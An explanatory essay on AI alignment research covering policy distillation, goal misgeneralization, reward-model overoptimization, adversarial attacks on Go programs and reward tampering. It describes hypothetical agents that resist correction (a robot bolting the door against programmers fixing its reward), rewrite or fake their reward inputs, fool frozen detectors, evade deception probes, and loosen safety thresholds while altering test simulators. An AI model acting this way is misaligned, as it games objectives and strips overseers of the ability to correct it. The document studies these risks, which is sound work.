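Removing search from a trained program shows how much its policy has learned from search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 percent of games. The raw network, always playing the move it rated most probable, was 2,130 points weaker than the full program but only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

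Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled a different planner, the leading chess engine Stockfish. They had it evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15 billion evaluations, and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict them. The transformer plays whichever move has the highest predicted evaluation, without looking further ahead. They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, with and without search.

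*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a newer measurement from a program that takes under five seconds per move on one consumer graphics card. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the gap within each row is very informative.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
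| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |
| Self-play program of 2026 | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The last gap is large partly because that program ran 100,000 searches per move, while AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations in these tests. The final tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

Better networks have not made search unnecessary. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network for the chess engine Leela on the results of Leela's own searches. The network added over 100 rating points to the full engine, which then beat Stockfish in major tournaments while still using search.

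Some of the loss comes from the training targets. Stockfish's evaluations gave every forced win a score of 100 percent, whether checkmate was three moves away or five, so the transformer was not trained to prefer the faster win. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost, and Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, identify two more general causes. First, a search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. Second, the training games come from players that do search, whereas a policy on its own makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. The researchers trained Leela's released network further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on checkmate-in-four puzzles rose from 77 to 81 percent,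 and its playing strength held steady or improved slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in overall playing strength.

Policies keep more of their performance without search in many other tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero agents that searched throughout training but not in the final test kept a median of 90.3 percent of the full agent's score. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training and didn't search in the test reached 46.7 percent. The policy had therefore learned most of what search contributed, except in Go and in a pendulum-balancing task, where searching during the test remained important.

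TD-MPC2's policy learns from its critic instead of copying the planner. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that this policy performs worse than the planner on difficult locomotion tasks. The weaker policy also harms the planner, because the critic estimates what that policy would achieve from the end of each plan. The paper instead trains the policy to imitate the planner.

### Old objectives and wrong goals

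Suppose the gardener plants a seedling that rots if it gets wet, and adds a 20-point penalty to the hand-written code for watering its bed. A planner that runs this code on predicted states would stop watering the bed immediately. A distilled policy that had learned to water it with probability 0.99 would keep doing so until it was retrained, as would DreamerV3's policy. Retraining the distilled policy takes an extra step, because a planner has to choose actions under the new code before the policy can copy them. If someone reversed the rules of chess so that the checkmated player won, AlphaZero's raw policy would keep playing for checkmate as skillfully as before.

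A policy can also learn the wrong goal without anyone editing anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often went past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent, trained in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner, kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

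*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But the experimenters already knew that the coin's position was what they had to vary.

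The CoinRun agents had no planner, but distilling a policy from one would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a planner used the true reward code and an accurate model of the game. It would find the coin wherever it was. In the training levels, however, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so a policy could copy the planner perfectly by learning to go right. If the coin were then moved, the policy might run past it. A planner that used a learned reward head could fail too, because the head would have been trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall.

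### Planning inside a policy

An agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with no built-in planner or world model. They looked for planning-related concepts in the network's internal activity and traced how plans formed there. Changing these plans directly also changed the agent's behavior, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a correlation. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when these plans appeared. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the present and backward from the goal at the same time.

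*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela chess policy that won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100, using one pass through the network per move. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this kind represent good moves several turns ahead. They also describe an experiment on puzzles with a single winning move, in which the middle layers often found the move but the last layer replaced it with a safer one. The network apparently learned this preference in training, since the rules of chess don't reward safety.

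These results suggest that a distilled policy may be more than a set of reflexes. If a policy contains its own search, that search must have some criterion for ranking plans, and the criterion is in the trained weights, where a programmer can't simply replace it. None of these studies found an internal copy of the reward function, but they suggest that an agent with no planner in its source code could still pursue a goal flexibly.

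### Is reward the target?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether trained agents try to obtain reward. One side proposes a practical test, which counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. For example, the greenhouse robot could be made to choose between pulling a lever that adds 5 points without watering anything and watering a dry bed while the reward code is switched off.

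On this view, reward in ordinary policy training is a signal for updating weights. It strengthens whatever computations came before it, which may not include any concept of reward. In CoinRun, only coins gave reward but the agent learned to go right, which fits this view well.

Their critics answer that this describes only agents without planners, and that agents with planners are more important. AlphaZero searches for winning positions, and a long enough search would cover the whole game and score every ending by the actual rules, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network stores a summary of the search, which doesn't change the search's purpose. The critics point out that Go programs like it give up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain. They are maximizing the chance of winning, which is what the rules reward, rather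 than a proxy such as the size of the lead.

The first side accepts that a search optimizes reward if it scores every outcome with the true reward. But it argues that AlphaZero mostly doesn't do this, because its search usually stops at positions that only the learned value network can score. The number of possible chess positions supports this argument for practical searches. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each player can lead to about 900 positions, more than an 800-simulation search can visit. The guarantee about a complete search is correct but has little bearing on a program that has a few seconds to move.

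Training might still bring the value estimates close to the true reward, as the critics expect, and it largely has in chess. The skeptics doubt this would happen for an AGI in a changing world, where the AGI can try only a tiny fraction of the possible actions and many are irreversible. They also ask how anyone could write reward code that scores an idea such as a new kind of microscope before it exists.

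Specifying the agent resolves much of the dispute. A planner that scores outcomes with the hand-written code optimizes reward to the extent that its predictions are accurate. AlphaZero optimizes a learned estimate of its chance of winning, though near the end of a game its search can also use final results determined by the rules. A distilled policy acting alone uses neither the hand-written code nor a learned estimate of winning to choose its actions. It could still have learned to seek reward for its own sake, particularly if its training included levers that gave points without accomplishing anything else.

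### Keeping the policy in line with the objective

Designers could let the planner choose the actions and use the policy only to suggest plans. This restores the objective's influence, but an outdated policy can keep the search from finding the better plan. Suppose the old policy gives the seedling's bed a probability of 0.99 for watering and 0.01 for leaving it alone. The new penalty has lowered watering's rescaled estimate to 0.3, and untried actions start at 0. Under MuZero's selection formula, the search would run about 760 simulations before it first tried leaving the bed alone, so a 50-simulation search would never try it. Adding random noise to the policy's probabilities, as AlphaZero does to encourage exploration, would help. Removing the policy's guidance is risky, because He and colleagues found that extra simulations did little to make up for its absence when the search used MuZero's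 learned model.

Planning also takes time. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) proposes planning only at some steps, because a robot that plans for too long acts on outdated information and earns less reward. The benefit of planning can also be modest. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) proves that looking $H$ steps ahead reduces the effect of errors in the agent's value estimates to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ of what it would be without lookahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and three steps, this bound is 0.81, so the errors could still have about four-fifths of their former effect.

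Another approach is to let the policy act and check some of its decisions against the planner. If the robot checks one decision in 100, and its policy makes a serious mistake in one decision in 10,000, a check will catch a mistake about once in a million decisions. At five seconds per decision, that takes about two months of continuous operation, during which the robot makes about 100 such mistakes. Checking only when the policy's confidence is low would take less computation, but a policy that has learned the wrong goal may still have high confidence. The check is also less independent if the planner shares the policy's encoder, as with SafeDreamer's two heads.

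The comparison can instead take place during training. *Beyond Policy Alignment* describes a loss that penalizes the policy for choosing actions to which the planner gave low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-Q(z,a) - \beta \log \mu(a \mid z)\big] - \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate for an action, $\mu$ is the planner's stored distribution, and the last term rewards variety. With $\beta = 1$, an action with probability 0.5 under the planner adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. This penalty keeps the policy close to the planner while the objective stays the same. After an edit to the objective, the stored distributions still reflect the old one, so the penalty would pull the policy back toward watering the seedling until new planning data replaced them.

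The remaining option is to distill again after every change, which is the most direct remedy but can take a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and used 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. A small edit to a robot's reward might need far less, but the new planning data has to cover the situations the edit affects, including those the robot reaches only through the policy's mistakes. For example, if the seedling's bed is used only in spring and the retraining data comes from autumn, the robot could still drown the seedling.

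## Frozen learned detectors under optimization pressure

The penalty for watering the seedling was easy to write because the code only had to identify one bed. A penalty for upsetting the gardener would need a learned detector, which designers could train on labeled examples, freeze and place in the objective module. The objective then keeps every mistake the detector had when they froze it, and the planner favors any plan that scores well because of one of those mistakes.

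### Byrnes's prosociality classifier

Byrnes works out one possible design for the social drives LeCun proposes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The robot starts by moving at random while its camera records. Hired workers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The designers combine the ratings into a weighted average in which only pain counts negatively. They train a network to predict this average from a frame, then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model.

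His example of an AI that keeps people on a morphine drip could happen even if the network made no mistakes. The patients look joyful, praise the AI and feel no pain, so an honest worker would give the scene the highest ratings. More labels or a bigger network would not help, because the five questions leave out most of what people care about.

Even with better questions, the detector and the critic could still make errors. Suppose the greenhouse robot has a frozen detector that scores the gardener's happiness from 0 to 10, and a critic that predicts the detector's future scores.

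| Plan | Gardener's real happiness | Detector's later score | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the beds | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hang a poster of smiling faces in front of the camera | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Rebuild the greenhouse overnight | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The poster fools the detector itself, whereas rebuilding the greenhouse fools only the critic, which has no experience of such a plan. In Byrnes's version of the poster case, an AI gets high scores from movies of happy people, starts editing its own movies, and discovers that certain strange textures raise the score even further.

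The detector reports 2 after the rebuilding, so training lowers the critic's estimate for similar plans, but the old greenhouse is already gone. The poster produces the 9 that the critic predicted, so the robot has no error to learn from and will keep hanging posters.

A reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the latent state as input instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the detector in unfamiliar situations but could make labeling much harder. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which of those facts the latent state represents, and the workers labeling the data can't tell that from a list of numbers. Another reader suggested starting with a network already trained on large amounts of video. Byrnes had assumed designers would do this anyway, and he doesn't think it is the hard part.

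### Why search picks out the mistakes

If a detector's errors are random, they average to zero over plans that the robot chooses without looking at the score. They don't average to zero over the plans with the highest scores, because a plan is more likely to reach the top if its error happens to be positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the true value $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then

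$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, a plan that scores 6 is worth only 3 on average. Plans with higher scores are still better on average, so more search does no harm.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the detector wrongly gives one plan in 1,000 a score higher than any correctly scored plan can reach. A planner that compares 10 random plans has about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9 percent. The planner chooses such a plan whenever the list includes one. A planner that uses gradients may need far fewer attempts, since it can start from an ordinary plan and repeatedly adjust it to raise the detector's score, moving toward the error.

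Search picks out the critic's errors in the same way, so a plan can win because of either network's mistake.

### The 2022 experiments with a gold scorer

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Companies often train such models with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgment. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

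They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed these formulas:

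$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off.

For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 answers to reach. The scores below are in standard deviations above the original model's average.

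| Answers compared | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The proxy score is highest with 60,000 answers, but the chosen answer is worse than the best of 10. The researchers chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But single questions don't follow the average curve closely. With 30,000 answers, the top one was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

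Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they remained useful under more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, which suggests that a stronger optimizer doesn't necessarily do more damage. However, the researchers tested only two language model sizes, and they warn that the trends may not hold once models can manipulate the proxy. Their gold scorer was also a network, so the experiments don't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

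*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so overoptimization persists even without an explicit proxy.

### Results from 2026

The detector that does best on a test set can be the wrong one to freeze. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, with a larger model as the gold scorer. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold scorer more often on stories written by people. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

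One reasoning judge with 4 billion weights matched the gold scorer's verdict on 83.2 percent of test pairs. The writer trained with it reached a gold rating of 803 Elo, but further training lowered that to 501, below the 542 of a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size. The writer trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961. Some reasoning judges saved partway through training also produced better writers than the finished versions did, despite being less accurate.

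The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain the difference between them. The gold scorer agreed with readers' votes on only 79 percent of pairs, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Whichever kind of judge is better, accuracy on a test set doesn't show how well it will score a writer in training, because the test set contains ordinary stories and the writer soon stops producing those.

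More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from optimizing against a proxy:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $K$ is how far the optimized model may diverge from the original. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization can't increase the real gain and may reduce it. If the formula holds exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons requires quadrupling $\log M$, which takes a trillion comparisons.

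In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this curve fit the peak gold score well. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit about equally well, and if the logarithm is right, doubling the gain would take a million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have tested the law only with methods that choose among or reweight existing answers, not on a model in training.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that optimizes almost perfectly. In its example, software runs an energy grid and loses points for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that was meant to test its code. The risk comes from the agent's competence, because a clumsy agent could not have done much harm.

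They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(V \,\|\, q)$$

$V$ is the lowest acceptable average result, on a scale up to 1. $q$ is slightly more than an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are $V$ and $q$. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried.

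How alarming this is depends mostly on $q$. With $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues think specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. If it takes one terabyte, the same formula gives a limit of about 500,000 terabytes. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a trained detector is useful because similar scenes tend to have similar labels. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. The argument gives a good reason to distrust a frozen objective given to a very capable agent, but it doesn't establish how much information a real detector would need.

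### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Training in these experiments pushed the language models toward higher proxy scores, but didn't otherwise direct them to find weaknesses in the proxy. Researchers have tested Go programs more harshly by training opponents specifically to beat them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that defeated KataGo, a superhuman program that combines a trained network with search. They won by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged, even though they were not strong Go players. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyze their games, but apparently nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

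KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions involved, in which stones form a ring on the board. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of its practice games started from such positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more of them. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained opponent won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network, which was running 65,536 simulations per move. A human expert could learn to carry out the attacks too.

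Larger reward models resisted optimization better in the 2022 experiments, and larger judges usually trained better writers in 2026. But this kind of improvement doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a search for its weaknesses. KataGo's network judged ordinary positions far better than any person and still misjudged positions that a much weaker player could create.

A planner with a frozen detector is in a similar position to the attackers, since it can run the detector as often as it likes and the detector never adapts. The planner may even have an advantage, because its errors can be harder to notice. When a Go program's network is wrong, the program loses the game and its developers find out. If the greenhouse robot hangs a poster, its score goes up, and the error is found only if someone notices that the gardener isn't smiling.

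### Detectors that read a network's internal activity

Byrnes mentions a possible way around both kinds of error. If people could understand a trained critic well enough, they could check directly whether a plan appeals to the agent for the right reasons, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. Researchers already train small detectors, called probes, to read concepts from a network's internal activity. Using a probe as a reward is riskier than using it as a monitor, because the network may learn to hide the activity the probe detects without behaving any better.

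Results so far are mixed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a language model for correcting its own false statements. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't disguise the activity they read. The complete system made 58 percent fewer false statements, but most of the improvement came from using probes to flag errors as the model wrote. Training alone accounted for 10 percentage points. The researchers found little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, though they say more optimization might change that.

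Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried a similar approach on a much smaller model. When they used probes to choose the model's preferred answers for training, it became less toxic and the probes stayed accurate. When training directly adjusted the model's activations to lower the probe's score, the original probes became slightly less accurate, but newly trained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Each result comes from a single run. *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes models that learned to evade a deception detector in a coding task, and others that stayed honest when the penalty was strong and training couldn't move them far from the original model.

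These results support designs in which training can't change the detector's input, such as planners with frozen encoders. Such designs don't protect against the poster, which changes what the camera sees without changing any network.

### Remedies and what they cost

Designers could train several detectors and distrust plans that the detectors disagree about. Suppose three detectors each give a familiar plan a score of 6, and give a new plan 4, 8 and 9. The new plan has the higher average, 7, but a robot that counts only the lowest score would choose the familiar one. If the new plan was really worth 7, the robot has given up a point, and it will keep losing value this way whenever a good plan is unusual enough to make the detectors disagree.

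Like reward heads, detectors trained on the same data can share an error, such as giving the poster a 9. Aouad and colleagues say that ensembles and pessimism can reduce over-optimization, and they cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that pessimism can succeed where an ordinary estimate fails, provided the training data covers the relevant cases. An inventive planner is likely to reach cases the data doesn't cover. Wehner and Fritz found that an ensemble of ten probes had little practical advantage over simply retraining.

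The evidence for limiting optimization is better. In the earlier example, stopping at 147 answers would have avoided the whole decline. But finding the peak requires the gold score, which designers of a real detector don't have. They would have to estimate a safe limit and accept any benefit lost by stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence from the original model worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

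Marklund and colleagues prove that, with some limit on optimization, an agent can do better than one that knows nothing, even if its objective contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists for some objective, but not how to find it for the objective a designer has. Byrnes sees some promise in making an AI avoid unfamiliar plans, but he thinks the obvious methods would cripple its ability to learn new things and do research. Those abilities matter a great deal to the people who want such an AI, so they would be tempted to relax the limit each time it blocked something useful.

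A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, takes plans from a trusted source, such as a policy that imitates people, and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth. If the detector badly overrates one plan in 1,000, the quantilizer has at most a one in 100 chance of picking such a plan, whereas a search for the best of 10,000 plans would almost certainly choose one. But a robot that makes a decision every five seconds could pick one as often as every eight minutes or so, so the trusted source has to be very safe already.

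Quantilizing also gives up much of the value that search can find. If the plans' true values follow a bell curve and the detector is perfect, plans in the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages about 3.85. Pure imitation gives up more. Marklund and colleagues point out that an objective based on outcomes could reward an agent for curing cancer even though no person knows how, whereas an agent that only copies people cannot find a cure this way.

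Regular relabeling allows more optimization because people can correct the detector as the agent reaches new situations. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, the gold score is about 0.70 with one round, 1.39 with two and 2.08 with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69, so each additional round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes these diminishing returns.

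Labelers have to understand what they are looking at, which limits the agent to plans whose results they can judge. They can correct the detector's error about a poster after someone notices it, but they can't undo a plan's permanent damage. KataGo's developers kept adding positions as players reported them, and new attacks still worked. Relabeling also means the detector is no longer frozen. Someone has to replace part of the objective module while the agent is in use, which a capable agent might try to prevent.

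## Agents able to change their own objective module

An agent capable enough to stop people from replacing its objective module may also be able to rewrite the module itself. LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable in that training doesn't change it, but its code is still on a computer that a robot might reach. Engineers can isolate or encrypt the code. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect such barriers to hold against ever more capable agents, so they ask which agents would gain anything by getting past them.

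"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. In the first, an agent tampers with the reward function by changing its code or by interfering with the feedback that people use to update it. In the second, the agent leaves the code alone and gives it false inputs. For example, a greenhouse robot might spray its moisture probe so that dry soil registers as wet.

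### Judging a rewrite by the old function or the new one

Suppose the robot has ten steps left and receives 1 point for each step it spends doing its intended task. Rewriting the reward function takes one step, and the new function gives 10 points a step whatever the robot does.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the reward it will receive from whichever reward function is in place at the time. It expects 9 × 10 = 90 points from rewriting the function and 10 from working, so it rewrites the function.

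Another kind of agent scores every predicted future with the function it has now. After the rewrite, the robot would have no reason to water anything, so by its present function the remaining nine steps are worth nothing. It compares 0 with 10 and works. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. At step $k$, the two agents maximize

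$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\Theta_t$ is the version of the reward function in place at step $t$.

LeCun's planner would belong to the second kind, because its current cost module scores every imagined state. MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer could end up closer to the first. They learn to predict reward from the numbers they receive, so if one of them happened to make a rewrite that gave 10 points a step, training would teach it to predict 10 points for doing the same again.

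### Resistance to correction

An agent that judges the future by its current objective function has a reason to protect that function, even from the people who wrote it. Suppose the programmers discover that they have been rewarding the robot for watering the wrong beds, and they plan to fix the code after the second of its ten steps. The corrected robot would water other beds, which are worth nothing under the old function, so letting the programmers in is worth 2 points. The robot bolts the greenhouse door instead, because that takes one step and leaves nine for watering the original beds, which is worth 9 points.

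The robot reaches this answer because it foresees that it will act differently after the correction. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change in the agent's preferred plan from one step to the next. Their alternative is a "TI-ignoring" agent, which plans as if its present function will continue to determine all its actions. This agent values letting the programmers in at 10 points and treats the bolt as a wasted step. Once the programmers have changed the code, it acts according to the new function.

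| Agent | Rewriting vs. leaving the code alone | Bolting the door vs. letting programmers in |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 vs. 10: rewrites | Depends on what the corrected function pays |
| Current function, TI-considering | 0 vs. 10: leaves it alone | 9 vs. 2: bolts the door |
| Current function, TI-ignoring | 9 vs. 10: leaves it alone | 9 vs. 10: lets them in |

The TI-ignoring robot leaves its code alone only because a rewrite would take a step. If a useful action would corrupt its objective function as a side effect, the robot would not try to avoid it. Designers therefore have to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the ability to make corrections. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) favors agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves, because only those agents perform well by their own function when self-modification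 is possible. If that function is wrong, however, performing well by it may not produce what the designers want.

Everitt and colleagues describe a small example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can switch the reward for either object between −1 and +1 by stepping on certain tiles, and if it visits the user, the user sets both rewards correctly. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

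Some ordinary algorithms may already train agents without teaching them to avoid correction. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* summarizes work by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt on agents whose actions a person can override. Q-learning, a common algorithm, computes each value as if the agent will take its best action next. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next, so an agent trained with it can learn to avoid overrides that reduce its reward.

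One condition of the guarantee for TI-ignoring agents is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read a robot's code, for example, the robot might rewrite that code to convince them that it would cooperate.

An agent could also treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's corrections as evidence about it, which would give it a reason to seek corrections. But the designers have to specify how corrections relate to what people want, and a mistake in that specification could make the agent dismiss a valid correction. Everitt and colleagues also mention that an agent might interrogate its user by force to get information about the reward function.

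### The delusion box and model-based utility

An agent that uses its present objective function to judge changes to its objective can still fake that function's inputs. Ring and Orseau analyzed this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which an agent can program to replace its observations before they reach it.

A reward-seeking agent would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at all times. If the agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, and $P$ is its estimate of the probability that the box exists, it will start using the box by the time

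$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, that is about 67 percent, and exploration can make the agent much more certain. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would fake observations of success, and one that tries to predict its observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau found that only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from invented observations.

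A deluded agent might still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the delusion box supplies full reward for as long as the code survives.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility from the agent's learned world model instead of from its observations. He compares this to caring about his dogs' happiness even when he cannot see them, and a false view of them would make it harder for him to look after them.

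In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that holds its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. A delusion box would let it choose what it sees, but not where the switch is, so the agent leaves the box off because its average would fall to 0.5.

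Hibbard offers two such examples and no general proof. He notes that the incentive to keep watching disappears if the agent can predict the world perfectly without looking. A more practical difficulty is that programmers have to refer to part of a model before the agent has learned it. "The variable that is observed" is enough to identify the switch, but a utility function that equals 1 "when John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

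According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the problem of agents seizing their reward signal "vanishes" if they instead evaluate outcomes with a built-in utility function. The problem could return if an agent's object recognition is only decent on average, because the agent could fool it, for example with a poster of smiling faces. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies another loophole, in which agents that learn their utility function from evidence could steer that evidence toward a function that is easier to satisfy.

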